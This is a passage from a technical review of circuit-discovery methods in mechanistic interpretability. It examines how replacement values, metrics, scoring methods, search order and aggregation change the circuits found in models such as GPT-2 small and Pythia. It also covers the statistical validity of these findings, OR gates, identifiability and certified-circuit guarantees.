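Which circuit is correct can depend on the replacement values used in patching. The clearest evidence comes from a compiled model, where researchers know the exact computation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined the Tracr model that computes the proportion of tokens that are an "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Patching that edge with its value from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge does not belong in the circuit. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information and changes the output, so under this method the edge does belong in the circuit.

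Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC and two other methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods patched in values from other prompts. None of the three fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit that matches their replacement values, and had all three work on edges. All three then recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues also retested the hand-made IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, for which Wang and colleagues had reported that 87% of the logit difference remained. Each change to the test moved this figure:

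- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised it substantially, to a median well over 100% in one version. (Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that testing whole components can also flatter a circuit.)
- Using values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered it. The difference was significant for components (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit's description requires it, lowered it.
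- Averaging over more prompts to compute the replacement values raised it.

Using more prompts would resolve only the last of these differences, which arises because an average over a few prompts is a noisy estimate of the average over all of them. The other three change what the circuit must do to pass the test. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier papers and found that no two had used the same combination of choices, so their faithfulness scores are not directly comparable.

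One replacement value can also look better than another because it was used both to find the circuit and to test it. In MIB, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small when it used corrupted-prompt values and 0.29 when it used averages (lower is better). MIB tested both circuits with corrupted-prompt values, which favours the first. In a small model with a known circuit, averages were slightly better at ranking true edges above false ones, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 for corrupted-prompt values (chance is 0.5).

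Whether a circuit works can also depend entirely on the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains existing models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, then tests the resulting circuits using replacement values from corrupted prompts. With average values instead, the Docstring circuits in two models had an accuracy of 0.00, while the one in a third model still reached 0.92. Circuits in the original models were similarly sensitive to the replacement value when a comparable share of edges was ablated.

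### The output metric

Zhang and Nanda show that measuring probability can fail to reveal a component that works against the right answer. They swapped the names to create a corrupted run, then patched clean values into it. Patching a harmful head should lower the probability of the right name, but that probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that.

The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the two-standard-deviation rule could detect a harmful head only if its effect was −0.027 or lower. Head 11.10, one of the two known harmful heads, had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. More prompts wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the metric, probability, which can't fall below zero. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.0005, and neither harmful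 head was detected. The logit difference has no lower limit and detected both.

By design, the logit difference also misses heads that raise the logits of all names equally, since they do not change the difference between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda regard this as an advantage because such heads do not help the model choose between the names. A researcher who wants to know why the model produces a name at all needs another metric.

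### The scoring method

Exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG can all estimate the same μₑ(s). If their estimates would still differ with unlimited prompts, at least one of the methods is biased. But two researchers who use different corrupted prompts can get different results and both be right.

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models close parentheses in Python code. After "print(str(691", for instance, the model should produce two closing parentheses. In preliminary tests, edge attribution patching and similar approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. They therefore used exact patching, but scored only attention heads and kept every MLP layer in the circuit to limit computation.

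With exact scores, Rai and colleagues found circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 for every task that a model could do, though some of the circuits were large. In Llama-2 7B, 9 heads were enough for one closing parenthesis and 50 for three. GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 heads for two, counting each head separately at each token position. The study is a useful warning about gradient scores, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because Rai and colleagues give no faithfulness figures for the failed attempts, and keeping all the MLP layers would itself make a circuit more faithful.

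The circuit that ACDC finds also depends on the order of its search. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) kept the threshold fixed and changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, and the circuits varied substantially. A single run does not reveal this variation, and a larger prompt set would not average it out. Repeating the search in several random orders would at least measure it.

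### Averaging over prompts

Most studies take the mean score over prompts, or equivalently the sum. The median is less sensitive to extreme prompts, but it estimates a different quantity. If an edge matters in only one of 15 templates, its mean effect is small and its median effect is zero. Adding more prompts from those templates would not remove this difference.

Faithfulness also depends on how a researcher averages over prompts. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Miller and colleagues instead computed this ratio as a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave substantially higher results. Some individual prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent.

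*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces most of these extremes to small denominators, so they don't necessarily mean that the circuit failed badly. An error of 0.3 is 9% of a total effect of 3.4, but an error of 0.1 is 500% of a total effect of 0.02.

The paper also reports that faithfulness varied widely even when each prompt had its own circuit of about the same size, which rules out the explanation that a circuit built from average scores suits some prompts better than others. On prompts with a small total effect, importance was spread more evenly over the edges, so the top edges accounted for a smaller share of it. The circuit therefore recovers a smaller proportion of the effect on these prompts, although the absolute error is small.

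Small denominators probably explain the most extreme values that Miller and colleagues found, but not all the variation. The middle half of their prompts still spanned up to 50 percentage points, a range that a few outliers cannot widen. They recommend reporting how a circuit performs on its worst prompts as well as on average.

### Changing several settings

Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of settings on the same data in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table shows each circuit's size and its Jaccard index with the median circuit, a central one among the seven used as the reference. "Two-point" means averaging only the clean and corrupted gradients.

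| Scoring, aggregation, replacement value | Greater-Than: edges | Overlap | IOI: edges | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG-activations, sum, corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.13 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, median, corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.09 | 6 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, average | 28 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, average per position | 33 | 0.30 | 6 | 1.00 |
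| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.57 | 7 | 0.18 |
| Two-point, sum, corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.42 | 9 | 0.07 |

The lowest index for Greater-Than, 0.086 before rounding, corresponds to 3 shared edges out of 35. That circuit differs from the reference in both aggregation and replacement value, but aggregation had the larger effect. Changing only the replacement value added edges without removing any, because an index of 0.57 between circuits of 16 and 28 edges means that the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. The 10-edge circuit shares just 3 edges with the 28-edge one, so it can share at most 3 with the 16-edge one. Switching from the sum to the median therefore left an overlap of at most 3/23, or 0.13.

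The lowest value for IOI, 0.071, corresponds to one shared edge out of 14. Méloux and colleagues attribute it to the scoring method, but a second setting changed here too. Ordinary sampling variation also makes this value less striking. Bootstrapping the prompts with fixed settings gave an average index of 0.34 for this model and task, with a standard deviation of 0.26 across pairs, so values near 0.07 can't be rare. For Greater-Than, the bootstrap average was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which makes 0.086 more unusual.

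Many of these circuits are also poor models of the behaviour. The IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82% of prompts, and those for subject-verb agreement on 73 to 76%. All five IOI circuits that used corrupted-prompt values had the same error, 69%, even though they shared few edges. Perhaps they had little effect, so the output stayed close to that of the corrupted run. Measuring the error of an empty circuit would test this. Low overlap between circuits that don't work is weak evidence about how the model performs the task. The Greater-Than circuits are better evidence, since six of the seven disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts.

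In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits had errors of only 10 to 14%. EAP-IG-inputs found the same 20 edges with either the sum or the median, and with either corrupted-prompt values or plain averages. But switching the scoring method to EAP-IG-activations produced a five-edge circuit that shared only one edge with those 20.

The lowest index was due to unequal circuit sizes. In the version of Llama without instruction tuning, the two-point method returned a 448-edge IOI circuit. Its index with the 7-edge reference was 0.016, although the numbers imply that it contained all seven reference edges. *Circuit Condensation* suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the replacement value as more edges are ablated, so checking several replacement values is probably more important for small circuits than for large ones.

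A larger experiment on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small varied the settings and the resampling together and produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the circuits differed mostly in which edges they included from a small pool. The paper reports that only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of circuits, but its list of frequencies shows four above 80% and seven above 70%.

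### What a p-value leaves out

A p-value for an edge comes from testing a hypothesis about μₑ(s) at one value of s. It accounts for the choice of prompts but treats every other choice as fixed. The same is true of many stability scores. For example, *CircuitKIT* by default rediscovers the circuit on three resamples of the data, with the same metric and circuit size, and reports the average Jaccard index. A high index would not show that a different metric would give a similar circuit.

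A sensitivity analysis repeats the test under other reasonable settings. Here is an invented one for an edge tested on 400 IOI prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in each row:

| Setting | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" replaced, corrupted-prompt values | −0.060 | −0.089 to −0.031 |
| Second "John" replaced, average values | −0.045 | −0.074 to −0.016 |
| "Mary" and first "John" replaced, corrupted-prompt values | −0.010 | −0.039 to 0.019 |

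A paper that reported only the first row would give a p-value below 0.0001. The full table supports the narrower claim that the edge carries information about the repeated name. To find out whether two rows differ, a researcher should test the per-prompt differences, as with the ranking of edges.

How to correct for the extra tests depends on the claim. If the claim is that an edge has an effect under all three settings, each test must be significant at the 5% level, and no correction for the number of settings is necessary. A researcher who claims an effect under at least one setting has three chances of a false positive and must correct for them. Both claims also require the correction for the number of edges.

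For a whole circuit, the report should list the size, faithfulness and overlap with a reference circuit under each setting, along with the overlap that resampling alone produces. It can also give the share of settings in which each edge appears. That share isn't the probability that the edge belongs to the mechanism, because it depends on which settings the researcher chose, and the researcher could raise it by adding near-duplicates of settings where the edge appears. Choosing the settings before seeing any results prevents the researcher from selecting them to raise the share.

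Testing every combination of three corrupted prompts, two replacement values, two metrics, three scoring methods, two kinds of average and three sizes produces 216 circuits. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline produces only 10, but it misses cases where two settings matter only in combination. Gradient methods make the full set practical for small models, but with exact patching even 10 circuits may be too many.

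*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) includes an analysis of this kind for one setting, the recognition of repeated segments by protein language models, which predict missing amino acids. The main corruption replaced each amino acid in one copy of the repeat with its most similar alternative. Other corruptions shuffled the copy, masked it, or replaced half of it with dissimilar amino acids. For each corruption, the researchers found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 85%, then tested it under the others.

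The main corruption gave the smallest circuits, and the larger circuits from the other corruptions contained most of the components in the smallest ones. Faithfulness stayed similar when testing used a different corruption from discovery. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of corruption affects a circuit's size more than the mechanism the circuit identifies. They also repeated discovery on five samples of the data with the main corruption. Of the 180 attention heads in any of those circuits, 149 appeared in at least four. These comparisons cover whole heads and MLP layers, but two circuits can share a head and have different edges leading into it.

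## Do two different circuits mean two different mechanisms?

Two circuits found for the same task on different sets of prompts can differ because the model processes those prompts differently, or because the model has several interchangeable routes and the discovery method happened to keep different ones. Comparing the lists of edges can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers need further experiments.

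### When either edge is enough

Suppose edges A and B carry the same information to a head that needs it from only one of them. A researcher corrupts them on 100 IOI prompts and gets these invented results:

| Edges corrupted | Average change in logit difference | Standard deviation | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01 | 0.20 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.02 | 0.20 | −1.0 |
| A and B together | −2.00 | 0.80 | −25 |

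Corrupting either edge alone has no statistically significant effect, but corrupting both removes more than half of a logit difference of 3.5. Low power isn't the cause, because testing more prompts would only make the researcher more certain that each edge does almost nothing while the other is intact.

If the head instead needed both edges, all three rows would show a change of about −2.00. Each edge would be highly significant, but adding their separate effects would give −4.00, twice the pair's combined effect.

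A researcher can find interchangeable edges by patching several edges at once and measuring their joint effect. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and each pair needs its own forward pass on every prompt. Testing only pairs that enter the same input reduces this to about 1.6 million, which is feasible for a few prompts. This restricted test misses interchangeable edges that enter different inputs, as well as groups of three or more.

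### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these cases as logic gates. In an AND gate the receiving component needs all its incoming edges, in an OR gate it needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each edge contributes separately. They illustrate the gates with a toy model in which two heads each output a fixed number and a function takes the sum, x, as input. Both heads output 1 in the AND and OR gates, and they output 1 and 1.5 in the ADDER gate. Removing a head's edge sets its contribution to 0.

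| Gate | Output | Change from removing the first, the second, both | Change from restoring only the first, only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0, 0, −1 | +1, +1 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | −1, −1.5, −2.5 | +1, +1.5 |

Chen and colleagues run a discovery method with both noising and denoising, because noising misses OR edges and denoising misses AND edges. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. This roughly doubles the running time, whereas testing every combination of edges would take time exponential in the number of edges.

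EAP's usual scores miss both OR edges because the OR function saturates, so it is flat when both heads are active. EAP-IG should find them. As both heads go from active to removed, the OR function's gradient is 0 for half the way and 1 for the other half, so each OR edge scores −0.5. Each AND edge also scores −0.5, so EAP-IG would find those edges too but could not tell the two gates apart.

Chen and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much the receiving component affected GPT-2 small's IOI output. For OR gates, the effect was 0.28 with both edges intact, 0.27 with one removed and zero with both removed. For AND gates, removing one edge cut the effect from 0.50 to 0.04 or less. For ADDER gates, removing one edge roughly halved the effect, from 0.65.

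This pattern follows partly from the labelling, since an edge gets the OR label only if removing it alone does little. Removing whole circuits gives better evidence. After removal of a 2,000-edge EAP circuit found by noising, the model still got 35% of IOI prompts right, compared with 14% after removal of a circuit of the same size found with both noising and denoising. The noising circuit evidently left out edges that could sustain the behaviour.

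The gates also fit what the heads do. OR gates mostly receive edges from heads with the same function. For example, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name receive interchangeable edges from several induction heads. AND gates tend to combine heads with different functions. But the labels depend on the cut-off. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and get the AND label. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits at about the same size. They acknowledge that this comparison cannot identify other gates that may exist, such as XOR (exactly one of two inputs is on).

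A single mechanism can produce many circuits if it contains OR gates. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. Which OR edge is kept depends on the search order in ACDC and on the initial mask values in edge pruning. If a mechanism has 20 required edges and ten OR gates with two edges each, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest circuits, all equally faithful. Two of them chosen at random would share about 25 of the 35 edges they contain between them, for a Jaccard index of 0.71, which is below the proposed threshold of 0.8 for a stable circuit. Two that differ at every OR gate would have an index of 0.5.

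### When the criteria allow many explanations

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. In the model y = (a + b)x, the data determine the sum a + b, but not a or b separately, since a = 1 and b = 2 fit as well as a = 2 and b = 1. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. If several incompatible explanations meet them, none is identifiable, and collecting more prompts does not help.

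One study used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, giving 45,543 interpretations in total.

Starting from the algorithm did not single out one mechanism. The researchers took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps, even when the values of those steps were changed. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

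Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations per network from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the number of distinct explanations. The criterion does not require the smallest circuit, so a perfect circuit with a harmless extra edge counts as a second one. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so it is much easier to match than a language model's behaviour on thousands of prompts. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They accept that large language models may differ from their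 toy networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is the most thorough test in language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with others, so the model has no pattern to continue.

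In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the models' training data. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to word frequency. The researchers matched word length across the bands and used only lowercase words. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and repeated each condition three times with fresh prompts, which produced 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 repetitions).

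The circuits seemed to specialise, since in every model two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. But the difference in the Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032, and even repeats of the same condition produced quite different circuits. In the largest model, the average index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Some of the variation between repeats may come from the amount of data, since ACDC used 256 prompts for the smallest model and only 64 for the largest.

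Bayat Makou and colleagues ran transfer tests to find out whether the differences mattered. In these tests, a circuit found under one condition has to perform the task under another. On average, circuits did nearly as well on other bands as on their own. In the largest model, the circuits got 88% of prompts right on their own band and 86% on the others.

The result that fits the one-mechanism view least well also comes from the largest model. Circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on the two rarer bands, whose own circuits averaged about 83%. Circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, slightly above the 91% scored by those words' own circuits. Two specialised mechanisms should each do best on their own words, but the circuits for rarer words did better on both. The researchers explain this asymmetry by the larger size of those circuits. Rare words may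 still benefit more from the extra edges, perhaps only because accuracy on them had more room to improve.

The paper also describes a test that adds "band-specific" edges, meaning those found in only one band, to the edges found in all five bands. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the edges' own band and 73.3 points on the others. But in all five models, the gain on the edges' own band exactly equals the accuracy gap between the shared edges and the complete circuit. The researchers therefore seem to have added every remaining edge of the circuit, including those it shares with some other bands. If so, this is another form of the whole-circuit transfer test and doesn't isolate the edges unique to one band.

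Two other results support a common mechanism:

- **A shared core.** The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The stricter core of edges found in all five recovered only 14 to 71%. This is what OR gates would produce, since requiring unanimity discards any route that even one circuit replaced with another.
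- **Interchangeable repeats.** In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet circuits performed as well on the prompts from another repeat as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models.

A further experiment gives only limited evidence that the bands share a mechanism. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another. In models above 70 million parameters, the model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. In several models, however, the swap worked best at or near the last layer. The answer is almost complete by then, so the swap would work however the model had found it.

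### How small a difference could the tests detect?

The transfer test did detect an advantage for circuits on their own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which was significant in all five models (p ≤ 0.028). This is about as large as the smallest advantage the test had 80% power to detect, 1.3 to 2.6 points. The power calculation treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they come from only three sets of circuits, so the true power is probably lower and the p-values are probably too small.

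Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to the replacement values, because it disappeared when they used zeros and was not significant when they used averages. Neither check is strong. With zeros, the three largest models got almost no prompts right, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. With averages, the estimated advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than before. The test could not distinguish it from zero, but the data fit a small advantage at least as well as none.

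The positive control shows that the method can detect a large difference in mechanism. The researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of each prompt indicated which to use. One rule required copying a token from the prompt, and the other required recalling an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads in the later layers broke only the copying, and disabling MLP layers broke only the recall, which confirmed that the rules used different components.

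ACDC's circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeats of the same rule. Transfer efficiency is the gain that edges specific to one condition give on the other condition, divided by their gain on their own. It was 0.81 to 0.97 for the frequency bands but −0.06 for the two rules, so edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This control shows that the transfer test does not always find circuits interchangeable. But copying and recall are very different mechanisms, so the control does not show what result the test would give for mechanisms that overlap.

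Results were similar for another 75 circuits on subject-verb agreement. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeats from the same band. The core shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. The own-band advantage was 0.2 to 1.9 points and remained significant after correction in only one model.

### Keeping whole sources or only selected edges

The results of transfer tests also depend on which edges a researcher keeps when running the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges and corrupts the rest. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If an IOI circuit contains just the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9, source-level evaluation keeps all 113 edges that leave head 8.6.

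Source-level scoring can hide a circuit's failure. In the largest Pythia model, the strict core of edges found in all five conditions scored 12.4% at edge level and 97.4% at source level, a difference of 85 points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The strict core is deliberately incomplete, so the inflation would be smaller for a complete circuit, but these gaps still mean that a source-level score cannot validate a particular list of edges. Source-level scoring also makes transfer look easier, because it treats two circuits that select different edges from the same components as identical.

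### Redundant algorithms or redundant routes?

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* takes the opposite view of differing circuits. Because the model's IOI circuits depend on the sentence template, the paper concludes that the model uses redundant algorithms, roughly one for each kind of template. A person can solve all IOI prompts with one procedure: list the names, remove the repeated one and give the one that remains. The paper regards the model's redundancy as a sign of limited intelligence, on the theory that intelligence involves compressing many cases into a short rule.

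The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they ran different experiments:

| | Frequency bands | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | How common the words were | The structure of the sentence |
| Discovery method | ACDC, one circuit per set of prompts | Gradient scores, one circuit per prompt |
| Overlap between conditions | Almost as high as between repeats | Almost none between two groups of templates for subject-verb agreement |
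| Transfer tests | Every circuit on every condition | One pair of prompts reported in detail |

Changing the template is more likely to change the circuit's edges than changing word frequency. A new template can move the relevant word to another position, as with the altered noun in the subject-verb prompts, whereas information about a rare word can follow the same route through the model as information about a common one. Even if the edges differ, the model could still compute the answer in the same way once the information arrives.

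The discovery method matters because ACDC has to choose arbitrarily between interchangeable edges, which alone could produce most of the variation between frequency bands. Gradient scores averaged between the corrupted and clean prompts can be high for both edges of an OR gate, so arbitrary choices are a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two template groups. Their circuits barely overlap, probably because the model uses different routes for them.

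*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* does not establish that there are two algorithms, because it relies mainly on edge scores and overlap. A systematic test would be to extract at least two circuits of equal size from each template group and run each one, at edge level, on new prompts from both groups. If circuits worked only within their own group, the groups would need different edges. A researcher would still have to work out what those edges compute, since a circuit can fail on a new template just because it lacks the edge that brings the same information from a different position.

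### Reading the p-value of one edge

An edge's p-value depends on the state of all the other edges during the test. An OR edge can have a p-value of 0.6 in the intact model and below 0.001 after ACDC has removed its substitute, and both values are correct. A paper should therefore state whether the edge was patched in the full clean model, in a corrupted run or inside a circuit.

An edge may be important even if noising it gives a high p-value or a test shows that its effect is smaller than some minimum θ, because both results describe the edge's effect while its substitutes still work. Denoising the same edge is a second check that takes little compute. To show that a set of edges is dispensable, a researcher has to remove them all together.

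An edge can be significant for one kind of prompt but not another even if the model uses it for both. Suppose corrupting an edge lowers the logit difference by 0.30 on prompts with rare words and by 0.01 on prompts with common words, and a direct test confirms that the effects differ. The model may not use the edge for common words, or it may use it but have a substitute that compensates when the edge is corrupted. Corrupting the edge and its suspected substitute together would help distinguish these explanations. If this lowers the logit difference on common words much more than corrupting the substitute alone does, the edge was contributing there too.

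## Can circuits be made more stable?

Some differences between circuits for the same task come from interchangeable edges, and others come from sampling noise. Using more prompts reduces the noise, but more prompts are not always available or practical to use. Researchers have also tried filtering out edges that depend on the sample and using scoring methods whose results vary less between samples.

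### Filtering by sign

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, an entry to the 2025 competition on the MIB benchmark, first examines whether an edge's score keeps the same sign across data samples. A positive score means the edge helps the model do the task, and a negative score means it hurts. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges had EAP-IG scores that were positive on some of ten data samples and negative on others. The figure was 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Both figures exclude edges with an average score of practically zero.

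The entry removes such edges with a bootstrap filter:

1. Draw B datasets of the original size from the training prompts, with replacement. The entry uses B = 10.
2. Score every edge on each dataset, and compute the mean m and standard deviation s of its B scores.
3. Compute the interval m ± 1.96 × s/√B.
4. Keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold, on the positive or the negative side. Its score is then m.

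This interval is too narrow. In a bootstrap, s estimates the standard error of the edge's average score, so dividing it by √10 shrinks the interval to about a third of its proper width. If the threshold is zero, an edge passes when m is only 0.62 times s, even though about 27% of its resampled scores would then have the opposite sign. More than half of edges with no average effect would pass. With 15 resamples instead of 10, m would need to be only 0.51 times s. Using s instead of s/√B would correct the width.

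Even a correct interval would address only part of the instability. Two edges can each keep the same sign across samples and still swap places in the ranking, which can change a top-k circuit. Edges with uncertain signs usually have weak scores, so they matter mainly in large circuits.

### Choosing a better set of edges

The entry also changes how the circuit is built from the scores. It limits the number of edges that work against the answer by setting a positive-negative ratio, the minimum share of the k edges that must have positive scores. It first picks enough positive edges to meet this share, then fills the remaining places by absolute score. For example, if the scores are 0.9, −0.8, −0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and k is 4, ranking by absolute score selects two negative edges. With a ratio of 0.75, the entry picks 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 first and then −0.8, so only one edge is negative.

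The other change replaces greedy search with an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which each edge is either in (1) or out (0). The program maximises the total score of the selected edges under these constraints:

- The circuit has at most k edges.
- It includes the input and the output.
- Every other node in it has at least one selected edge coming in and one going out.
- If the researcher sets a positive-negative ratio, at least that share of k has positive scores.

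In the four-edge example used earlier for greedy search, the path through B has scores of 0.4 and 0.5, and the path through A has scores of 0.9 and 0.1. With room for two edges, greedy search takes the path through B, for a total of 0.9, while the integer program takes the path through A, for a total of 1.0. The path through A is not clearly a better circuit, though, because everything A receives has to pass through an edge with a score of 0.1. Similarly, the entry reports that in real models the integer program achieved much higher total scores than greedy search but only slightly better faithfulness. The integer program also becomes slow in large models.

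### Did the benchmark scores improve?

The entry reports its results in MIB's two metrics, CPR and CMD. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, the areas that define them are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The benchmark approximates both integrals from nine circuit sizes between 0.1% and 50% of the edges. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 over half the range and 1.2 over the other half. CPR is then 1.0, the same as for circuits that match the model exactly, but CMD is 0.2 instead of 0. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that support a behaviour. Arad and colleagues suggest CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the components that work against the right answer.

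*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalise a method for correctly giving harmful edges large negative scores, because the method will then include those edges early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. The positive-negative ratio is a way to avoid this problem.

The table compares greedy search with the entry's chosen combination for each metric. That combination was the integer program with the ratio for CMD (lower is better) and the integer program with the bootstrap filter for CPR (higher is better).

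| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.031 | 0.029 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.066 | 0.076 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.185 | 0.182 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.088 | 0.091 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Science questions (easy), Gemma-2 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

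Each combination improved four of the six results, mostly by very little. On average across the six, CMD became slightly worse and CPR rose by about 1%. A CPR above 5 is also a strange target, since it means the circuits exaggerated the model's preference for the right answer more than fivefold.

On the validation data, the filter alone raised CPR in all six settings but worsened CMD in four, including IOI in Qwen-2.5, where it rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Adding the ratio roughly halved the three largest errors, which suggests that the filtered circuits contained too many negative edges. Arad and colleagues suspect that the filter helps by suppressing edges with strong but inconsistent effects. In their private test of all three changes together, CMD was within 0.01 of the EAP-IG-inputs score in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, CMD was 0.45 with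 the changes and 0.14 with EAP-IG-inputs.

The entry filters out unstable edges and then reports faithfulness, but none of these figures measures stability. It is therefore still unclear whether two filtered circuits from different samples overlap more than two unfiltered ones. Computing the Jaccard index for each pair would show whether they do.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, aim for a guarantee that a few changes to the prompts cannot reverse the decision about an edge. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

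1. Delete each prompt from the dataset independently with probability p.
2. Run the discovery method on the prompts that remain, and record which edges it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count each run as a vote for or against each edge.
4. Label an edge "in" if its probability of selection is above a threshold τ, "out" if its probability of being left out is above τ, and "abstain" otherwise.

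The certified circuit contains only the edges labelled "in". An edge that the method selects in 70% of runs would win an ordinary majority vote, but with a τ of 0.95 it gets the label "abstain" and is left out.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument. Suppose two datasets differ in r prompts. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the discovery method then sees identical data and returns the same circuit. An edge's probability of selection can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ between the two datasets. If it is above τ on one dataset, it must be above one half on the other as long as

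τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

Solving for r gives the certified radius, the number of prompts that someone can add, delete or replace:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With a threshold of 0.95, the radius depends on the deletion probability as follows:

| Deletion probability | Calculation | Radius | Prompts left out of 100, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17 | 1 | 40 |
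| 0.9 | log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | log 0.55 / log 0.99 = 59.5 | 59 | 1 |

A larger radius requires deleting more of the data, which leaves the discovery method with less to work from in each run.

### What the certificate covers

Anani and colleagues state their results with 99.9% confidence. This confidence holds for all components jointly, because the algorithm in the appendix applies a Bonferroni correction over them, though the main theorem could be read as giving it for each edge separately. With 32,491 edges, each edge has to pass a test at a level of about 0.00000003. For a threshold of 0.95, an edge then needs at least 984 of the 1,000 votes.

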